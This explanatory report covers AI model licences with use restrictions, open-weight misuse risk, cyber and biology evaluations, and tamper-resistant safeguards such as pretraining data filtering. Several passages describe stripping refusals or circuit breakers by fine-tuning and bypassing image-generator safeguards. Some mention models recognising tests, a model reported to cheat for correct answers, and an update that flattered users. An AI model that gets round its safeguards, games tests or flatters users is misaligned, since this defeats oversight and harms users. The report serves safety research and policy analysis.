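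Contractor and colleagues expected the licences to work largely by deterrence, because company lawyers already check software licences and would steer engineers away from forbidden uses to avoid a lawsuit. But they conceded that an independent developer would struggle to enforce a licence against a large corporation, and that unenforced licences could make "ethics washing" worse by giving a false appearance of responsibility. They suggested that developers band together to publish lists of violations and find lawyers willing to work for free.

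The paper's sample licence lets the licensor end the agreement after a violation and demand the destruction of all copies. BLOOM's licence has no such clause and describes its copyright grant as irrevocable. It reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience has no technical way to reach a copy on someone else's computer.

### OpenRAIL-M and BigCode's changes

BigScience soon adapted the licence so that other developers could use it. Responsible AI Licenses, the group behind the RAIL family, describes the new version in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* as almost the same, with wording that also covers models that produce images or other content. The "M" stands for "model", and "Open" means that people may use, change and share the model freely as long as they keep the restrictions. Stable Diffusion used another variant, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M.

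BigCode wrote its own version of the licence for StarCoder. Its preamble, also in ScanCode LicenseDB, explicitly allows users to share commercial versions of the model. The licence also adds a ban on generating malware, according to a comparison of seven licences in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). BLOOM's licence would have covered malware only through general bans, such as the one on breaking the law, so a specific ban makes sense for a model that writes code.

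BigCode also made compliance with the restrictions an explicit condition of the rights it grants, a change that could matter more in court. In US law, violating a condition of a copyright licence may infringe copyright, whereas breaking an ordinary promise in the licence is only a breach of contract. Infringement usually brings stronger remedies. BLOOM's grant is also "subject to" its terms, but it leaves more room to argue about whether misuse violates a condition or only breaks a promise. For both licences, it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, since a training program produced them.

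### The dispute with the open-source movement

Open-source licences may not discriminate against fields of endeavour, but RAIL licences do, as their supporters mostly accept. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, call the conflict "obvious" and use the name OpenRAIL to distinguish these licences from open-source ones. They reply that restricting use can be worthwhile even if the result is not open source. One participant in the Open Source Initiative forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* says that BLOOM's licence mainly limits the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Because BigScience released most of its code under Apache 2.0, anyone with enough computing power could train their own model and use it without these restrictions.

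The Free Software Foundation went further in April 2026 and called RAIL licences unethical as well as nonfree. As quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it objected that the licences do not require developers to release the training data or code that users need to control their own computing. Apache 2.0 does not require this either, and many developers attach it to models whose data they keep private. The foundation's other objection, that use restrictions can give developers power over users, is stronger. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for instance, lists harmful uses but also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, a rule that concerns Meta's competitors rather than harm.

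The restrictions can also hinder harmless work. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread Yacine Jernite opened, a researcher complained about the duty to label machine-written text. The researcher worked on linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and a label would defeat the purpose. The ban on medical advice has no exception either, even for a hospital that has tested a fine-tuned version and has doctors check every answer. Some later licences allow medical use under professional supervision.

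In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, found the licence's wording unclear enough to wonder how much its drafters wanted to pursue unethical users and how much to express concern.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes BLOOM to answer patients' questions without testing it properly. The licence forbids medical advice, so if the company's lawyers read it, the company will probably choose another model or drop the product. The licence works best in cases like this, and changes little if nobody reads it. It is unclear who would sue over a breach, because BigScience never became a legal entity and had no budget for lawsuits, although individual contributors might claim to own rights in the model. An injured patient is not a party to the licence and would have to rely on ordinary law.

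A criminal who downloads BLOOM anonymously and uses it to write fraudulent emails is even less likely to be deterred. Fraud already carries much heavier penalties than a breach of licence, and the licensor could not see what happens on a private computer. The licence could help only if the criminal used the model through an online service. The service's terms would have to include the restrictions, so the service would have clear grounds to close the account. As Contractor and colleagues point out, cutting off access is much easier than going to court. But a service can write such a rule into its own terms without a RAIL licence.

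GPT-4chan is a real case of harmful use, though the licence of the model it was built on did not forbid such uses. The Gradient reports that on 3 June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about a model that imitated users of /pol/, a 4chan message board known for racist and misogynist posts. Kilcher had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from the board, and then let bots pose as people there. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer says the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts.

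Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, replied there that the company would keep the model available but switch off the demo. He called the experiment with the bots inappropriate, but thought researchers could learn from the model, which had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. After people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, critics asked for stronger limits, and Hugging Face hurriedly added a gate to downloads. It later blocked the model indefinitely. In another thread, *Conditions for availability*, a staff member said the company could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. By then others had put copies elsewhere. One reached the Internet Archive on 7 June, according to the archive's record for *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022).

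If GPT-J had carried BLOOM's restrictions, the bots would have violated at least two of them, by harassing people and by not disclosing that a machine wrote the posts. EleutherAI could have objected, but only after the posts had appeared. Publishing the model would probably have been allowed, because BLOOM's licence permits fine-tuning and Kilcher could have attached the same restrictions to his model. The licence would have made it clearer that the experiment was wrong, but it would not have stopped the model from spreading. Hugging Face could act within days because it controlled the servers, and it did not need a licence violation to do so. It had told Kilcher's critics that it knew of the model before release and regretted not asking for a delay.

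### How many models carry the restrictions

In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face and interviewed four developers who had chosen RAIL licences. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about how people might use it. The team counted again for their 2025 study, using a broader definition that included company licences such as those for Llama and Gemma.

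| Date of count | Models with RAIL licences | Share of models with any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| May 2025, broader definition | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The last number of models was calculated from the 12.1 per cent share and the total of nearly 650,000 licensed models. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, but between the last two counts the number of models nearly doubled while their share halved. Including the 3,566 models under Llama 2's licence in January 2024 would raise that month's share to 26 per cent and make the fall slightly steeper.

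Much of the early growth in RAIL licensing came from Stable Diffusion. Image generation was the most common use of RAIL-licensed models in the 2024 study, and people who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions. The adoption numbers therefore reflect the popularity of a few base models more than developers' preference for such a licence. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

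### What happens to the restrictions downstream

A restriction can bind later users only if developers pass it on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested whether they do. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them. They then analysed the code to keep only the projects that ran a model, which left 136,375, and scanned each one for licence files. They compared each model's licence with those of the projects that used it.

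Of 362,424 pairings of a model with a project, 128,568 (35.5 per cent) were judged to violate the model's licence. In 85 per cent of the violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Machine-learning licences here include RAIL and other licences written for AI models. Only 0.4 per cent of projects using models with machine-learning licences kept such a licence.

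These figures probably overstate how often developers break the rules. Many programs on GitHub contain no weights, only an instruction to fetch a model from Hugging Face, where the user can see its licence. BLOOM's licence requires agreements about the model to include its restrictions, but exempts the accompanying code. A developer whose program only loads BLOOM may therefore be free to release that program under the MIT licence. Jewitt and colleagues assume that such a program must include the model's terms. Without the violations of machine-learning licences, the violation rate would be about 5 per cent, and an EU compatibility table that has no special rules for those licences gives 3.2 per cent. The study supports the claim that users of these programs are unlikely to see the restrictions more strongly than the claim that a third of the pairings are unlawful.

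Fine-tuned models are a clearer test of compliance, because BLOOM's licence treats them as derivatives that must carry its list of forbidden uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licences of base models with those of the models derived from them, and found that when the licence changed, it tended to change from a restrictive one, such as OpenRAIL, to a permissive one. The paper concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Some of these developers may have kept the restrictions elsewhere in their documentation, so a changed licence label does not by itself prove a violation.

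### Enforcement and the return to Apache 2.0

McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not tested behavioural-use clauses, and no court case over a breach of a RAIL licence seems to have become public since. The visible enforcement consists of polite requests. On Hugging Face, a user called CarlosMF opened a discussion titled "BLOOM RAIL license restrictions not included in the license" with the maker of a model that writes Beatles-style poetry. The same user asked the makers of several Stable Diffusion derivatives to update their licences. Such reminders can correct a well-meaning developer's oversight, but they concern missing paperwork, and there is no comparable record of anyone stopping a harmful use.

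These licences are hard to enforce, largely because violations are hard to detect. Software can scan a project for a missing licence file, but it cannot detect whether someone is using a model to harass people. McDuff and colleagues suggest hidden marks that would help trace a model or its output, and a public system for reporting violations. Even with a reliable trace, the developer would still need money and a lawyer to enforce the licence.

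Some makers of fully open models have since chosen Apache 2.0, including IFM for K2 Horizon and Ai2 for Olmo. Ai2 had first released Dolma, Olmo's training data set, under a licence with use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues report that switching Dolma to an open data licence enabled Ai2 to release Olmo under Apache 2.0. Among companies, DeepSeek used restrictions for its V3 model and dropped them for R1, while Stability AI switched Stable Diffusion to an open-source licence and later went back to RAIL.

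Developers have practical reasons to prefer Apache 2.0. Company lawyers already know it, and it can be combined with most other open-source licences, whereas a licence with use restrictions conflicts with version 3 of the GPL, which does not allow such restrictions to be added. Contractor and colleagues also cite research in which software projects with permissive licences attracted more contributions. A developer who chooses Apache 2.0 gives up a legal claim against people who misuse the model, but no developer is known to have won anything with such a claim.

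## What an open release adds to the risk of misuse

Behavioural-use licences do little to stop people who set out to misuse a model, so some researchers and companies argue that developers should not release the weights of dangerous models at all. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is one of the main statements of this case. It concerns highly capable models, not every model that a university or volunteer group might publish.

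### The argument for restricting release

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, or see what they do with them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.
3. The model gives attackers something they would otherwise lack.
4. The added harm outweighs the benefits of release.

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that released weights can't be recalled. Critics object that comparisons with closed models overstate how safe those models are, because attackers use them too. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign that had been using its models. Many people also run open models through hosting companies, which know what models they host and could cut off abusers. These points narrow the difference between open and closed models but do not remove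 it. Anthropic could interrupt the spies because they depended on its servers, but no provider can cut off a group that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines.

Refusals are a weak barrier once the weights are public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Some open models don't refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and that the model refused none of them. The best objection is that refusals don't work very well in closed models either, particularly in computer security, where a request to look for flaws in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner, and the model's developer has to guess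 which. Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

Most of the disagreement is about whether open models give attackers anything they can't already get from search engines, textbooks, older hacking tools and other AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The paper adds that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

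Finally, someone has to weigh the harm of releasing a model against the benefits, which are lost if the model is withheld. Users of open models can keep their data private and need not worry that a supplier will change or withdraw the model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to weights. There is no agreed way to weigh these everyday benefits against a small chance of catastrophe, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method for assessing risk does not provide one.

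### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, given what people could already do without it. Suppose 100 attacks of some kind would succeed in a year without a model, and 104 succeed after its release. The marginal risk is four attacks, even if attackers used the model in 60 of the 104. Measuring marginal risk therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without the release, as well as a count of misuse cases.

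Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. They apply all six to digitally altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals or online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
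2. Describe the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and face-swapping tools later made it easier. By 2020, a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Limiting the software was already difficult, because it ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely.
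4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They allow non-experts to make sexual images of a specific person far more easily than with Photoshop. The makers of closed image generators can block such requests, but users easily get around the safeguards on open ones. Several incidents had already harmed real people.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can take them out of circulation. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions built for this purpose, and against the images themselves.
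6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the existing ones, and they can share the results on encrypted or anonymous channels.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case and that plausible defences seem hard. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police. Their conclusion is convincing, but it rests on incidents and on how the tools work, not on a measured increase. The 100,000 images came from older technology, and for open models they cite "vast amounts" of altered images without giving a number. A better count of images found online would be of limited help, because researchers could rarely tell from it which model someone had used or whether that person could have made the image without it.

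When they applied the steps to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, they judged six incomplete. This helps explain why the debate had been unproductive, since researchers who seemed to contradict each other had often covered different steps. Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that release open models, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Meta, but the paper still found a serious marginal risk in one of the two cases it examined.

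When many developers release models one after another, small marginal risks can compound into a large one. Each developer can compare its model with the best one already available and find that it adds little risk. But if every release raises the risk by 5 per cent, ten releases raise it by 63 per cent, even though none of them looked reckless. Comparing with the best available model is still right for a developer deciding about one model, because withholding that model would not undo the earlier releases. For a government or an industry setting general policy, the better comparison is with the models available at a fixed date.

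### Cyberattacks

In their second case, the use of AI to find flaws in software, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Open models have since become far better at finding flaws.

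AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the most detail on how such tests work. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might solve to others that require ten years' experience in computer security. It also ran models on simulated company networks. One of these has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and got as far on that network as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

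Other organisations have tested its successor, GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 is the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and six to seven months behind the best closed models. The index combines the results of many tests, about fifteen in the version Epoch AI described in June. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular.

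| Tester | Open model | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Level with closed models from 4 months earlier |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Level with a closed model from just under 7 months earlier |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of many tests | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Working attacks on a browser component | 50 successes in 410 attempts; Claude Mythos Preview had 56 |
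| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multistage attack scenarios | Completed 3 at least once; refused none |

Epoch's figure does not show that the gap has widened since July, because the two groups used different tests. The size of the gap clearly depends on the test. On the browser attacks, GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model released in April, only four months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this subject, but Irregular also called its own result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model.

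These tests may overstate what the models can do in a real attack. AISI's networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in public code, and its memory of that code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. It would not have that help with a company's private software. AISI's tests may also understate what the models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, as a determined attacker might.

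Open models can also make attacks cheaper. A full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An attacker who can afford dozens of tries may not need the most capable model.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* explains that attackers combined automated tools, originally made for testing a company's own defences, with either cheap and capable open models or access to models bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. The attackers did not exploit any new kind of flaw, but the NCSC said that weaknesses that might have gone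 unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

This shows that criminals use open models, but not how many of the attacks depended on them. Some attackers bought access to models from resellers, so without open models others might have done the same, at a higher price and with some risk of losing access. Free attack tools also appeared around the time attacks rose, and may have mattered as much as the models. The existing risk was also considerable. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. Most incidents at large organisations came through familiar routes such as phishing and misused accounts. The security company Sophos warns in *AI Security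 2026* (2026) that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records that investigators examine, so better counts will be hard to get, and the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than anyone can document.

The 2024 judgement that open models pose low marginal risk no longer seems reliable for the strongest ones. Releasing them openly probably leads to more, faster and cheaper attacks on organisations that have neglected basic security.

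AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair flaws before everyone has similar abilities. That gap of four to seven months is short for a hospital with old equipment. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Zhipu then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks would give defenders time for urgent repairs, but Epoch AI found in October that even a routine delay in distributing repairs has become dangerous. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, before the published fixes had reached users.

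### Biological weapons

The concern in biology is that a model might guide an untrained person through laboratory work that now requires years of practice. Models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests do not measure whether a novice can get useful answers from a model or has the manual skill to act on them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory to test whether AI helped them carry out biology tasks. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The researchers registered their plan before the trial and their statistical analysis before they knew who had used AI, which kept them from choosing the most favourable measure afterwards. Independent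 judges assessed the results.

This trial is the best public evidence on the question, and it counts against the claim that the models of that time gave novices a dangerous ability. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the trial divided its participants evenly, each group had about 76 people, enough to reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points on a task that half of people complete without AI. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old. Today's best open models trail the closed frontier by months, so they are probably more capable than anything the participants used.

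OpenAI approached the problem from the other end before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and kept the results private. This is a better test than examining the model as released, because it allows for what a malicious user might do with the weights afterwards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company wanted to answer two questions:

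- Could an attacker bring the larger model up to the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability? The company's safety advisers concluded that even its own advanced training methods did not achieve this. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below that level.
- Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology? On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might increase biological ability marginally.

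OpenAI judged its own product and had a commercial reason to want a favourable answer. But few attackers could match its engineers and computers, so a failure by OpenAI to make the model dangerous is fairly reassuring about that model. Its answer on whether the release would advance open models is less reassuring for the long run, because every later developer can give the same answer by pointing to gpt-oss and its rivals.

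Neither study covers the current open models. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, but a test score doesn't measure whether the model would help a novice in the laboratory. Another trial like Hong and colleagues', with a current open model and people with some training, would be much more informative than a higher score.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

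In July 2026, after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text, dated 24 July. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Open Athena, the non-profit that does most of the work on Marin.

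The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban for two main reasons. First, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI with or without a ban, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Second, they argue that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because thieves can steal it, outsiders cannot see how it fails, and reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

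Anthropic had not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He denied critics' accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed tighter controls on advanced chips, a crackdown on companies that train models on rivals' output on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

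Both sides therefore reject a ban and agree on many of the benefits of open models, but they differ on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, citing biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories argue mostly from computer security, where a defender can repair a flaw in every copy of a program once someone finds it. Amodei may be right about biology and the signatories about computer security.

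Even in computer security, the letter's claim that defenders need open models requires some qualification, because the best closed models are better than open ones and give defenders who have them a head start. But as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security work. A large bank can expect to get through this process, but an unpaid programmer who maintains widely used open-source software may find it easier to download GLM-5.3.

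Protections that wait for demonstrated harm come too late for an open model that has caused it, because its weights are already out. Testing before release avoids this problem, and developers of open models have more reason to do it than anyone else. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that most evaluations still do not compare a model systematically with existing tools. Without that comparison, a test can show that a model is dangerous but not whether releasing it would add any danger. Amodei also acknowledges that testing would need to be global, and include China, to be effective.

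The companies in this exchange have commercial interests at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, and several signatories build products on other companies' weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports the signatories' view that open systems are not inherently less secure, and warns that American rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. This is a reason to treat open and closed models alike where their risks are alike, but it does not show that the risks are the same once a model's maker can no longer withdraw it.

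### What follows for community projects

Community projects have so far built models well behind the frontier, so releasing them added little risk. BLOOM was about as accurate in English as the original GPT-3, which people could already pay to use. BLOOM also let people generate text unmonitored, but smaller open models such as GPT-NeoX already allowed that. Far stronger open-weight models were already available when Comma and Covenant-72B came out, so someone planning an attack would have no reason to choose either. Amodei's testing proposal reflects the same reasoning by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

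But these projects publish more than weights, and comparing models doesn't show what others can do with the rest. GLM-5.3 shows why the rest matters. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. Better post-training methods were enough to raise the success rate on one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model has to take control of a program, from zero for GLM-5.2 to 4 per cent of tasks for GLM-5.3.

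A fully open project publishes methods of this kind. Its own model may be too weak to be dangerous, but a reader could apply its methods to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which already have the abilities that expensive pretraining provides. The risk then depends on the best weights available anywhere. This harm is possible but so far undocumented, and there are good reasons to think the risk is usually small. The leading companies already know most of what community projects publish, and few criminals have the skill or the computers to train a very large model. Published data and code also help safety researchers, who can trace a dangerous ability to the text it came from and test what happens when they leave that text out.

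The balance would change in several situations, most obviously if a community model overtook the best open-weight model in computer security or biology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that are more capable than the best closed models. That threshold seems too high, because an open model that is nearly as capable as a closed one can still give an attacker something new if the closed model's maker can cut that attacker off.

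A community model could also become the strongest open model without improving much, because companies supply nearly all the leading open-weight models and may stop. Zhipu has already delayed one release over the model's hacking ability, and a government could forbid others. Copies already downloaded would remain but gradually fall behind, and the next release from a project like Marin or K2 Horizon might then be more capable than any model already available to download.

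A small, specialised model is a third possibility. One trained on detailed biological data could outperform general models in that field while trailing them everywhere else, and nobody could tell this from its size or average score. A published data set or training method could pose a similar risk if it made any strong model markedly better at dangerous work.

A project can check for most of this before release. It could fine-tune its own model for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did, and compare the result with the best open model. If it also publishes a new training method, it could try that method on a stronger open model and see how much it adds. Most volunteer groups lack the staff or secure computers for this work and would need help from a body like AISI. The check is hardly worth doing for a general-purpose model at the level of Comma, but a project should do it before deciding whether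 to publish a model that comes within a few months of GLM-5.3 in computer security.

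## Safeguards that last after release

A company that runs its own model can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an older version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and puts that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

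Screening, monitoring and account bans end at release because they are separate from the weights. A developer can publish a screening program with an open model, but users don't have to run it. Refusals trained into the weights are released with the model, but users can remove them.

A durable safeguard is meant to keep working after others have the model's weights and can fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it take a lot of work. Researchers usually measure that work by the number of tokens or fine-tuning steps an attacker needs, where each step adjusts the weights once.

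### Deep Ignorance: filtering the pretraining data

The main alternative to refusals is to keep dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. If a model never learned a subject, it lacks the knowledge to give useful answers even after someone removes its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology. The team, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters. They targeted "proxy" knowledge (fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods that overlap with what a dangerous project would require) rather than instructions for weapons. They used an existing collection of 24,453 scientific papers to define this target.

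The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of the target papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stayed in the training data.
2. A small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the target knowledge. The program removed documents that scored above a cutoff.

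The "strong" version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged. The "weak" version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens and used the second stage only for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. Even when both stages were used throughout, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed for training.

In a test, the word list caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. It removed 8.4 per cent of the main pretraining data, or about 35 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the loss of harmless documents because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

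They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about the target knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, without seeing the question. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The last column of the table shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

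| Model | Biology, choices visible (%) | Biology, choices hidden (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | – |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden. With the choices visible, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though hints remaining in the answers may explain some of the lead that was left. Filtering reduced general ability by half a percentage point at most. The weak filter's apparent gain is probably due to chance, and comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

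### How much retraining the filter withstood

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text but preserves them for ordinary text. The two methods worked about equally well before any tampering.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the target papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models the missing biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models' resistance matters because a business could otherwise accidentally remove a safeguard by adapting a model to its own documents.

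The team stopped the test at 10,000 steps, so the filter might have withstood more. But 10,000 steps is little training. It took two GPUs about 17 hours, or 34 GPU hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train each model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

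### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the target papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

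In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played this down, reasoning that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool gains little from a model that reads it out. O'Brien has since changed position. In autumn 2026 O'Brien worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the study had painted "a too rosy picture" and called filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. A model can be very useful even to someone who already has the information. O'Brien, for example, knows how to program but still benefits enormously from AI agents that automate experiments.

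This leaves open whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject but has good sources is nearly as useful as one that knows the subject. Human experts find answers online more effectively than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think models with more knowledge of a subject may have the same advantage, but they know of no direct test on large models. If so, filtering protects more than the test with abstracts suggests, because in that test the model didn't have to find the right paper or combine it with others.

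### Replications and objections

Later results are mixed. According to O'Brien, Anthropic's results were similar to those in *Deep Ignorance*, while OpenAI's were negative. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and suspect that success depends on the details of the filter. Comparisons are hard because developers seldom say how much data they removed.

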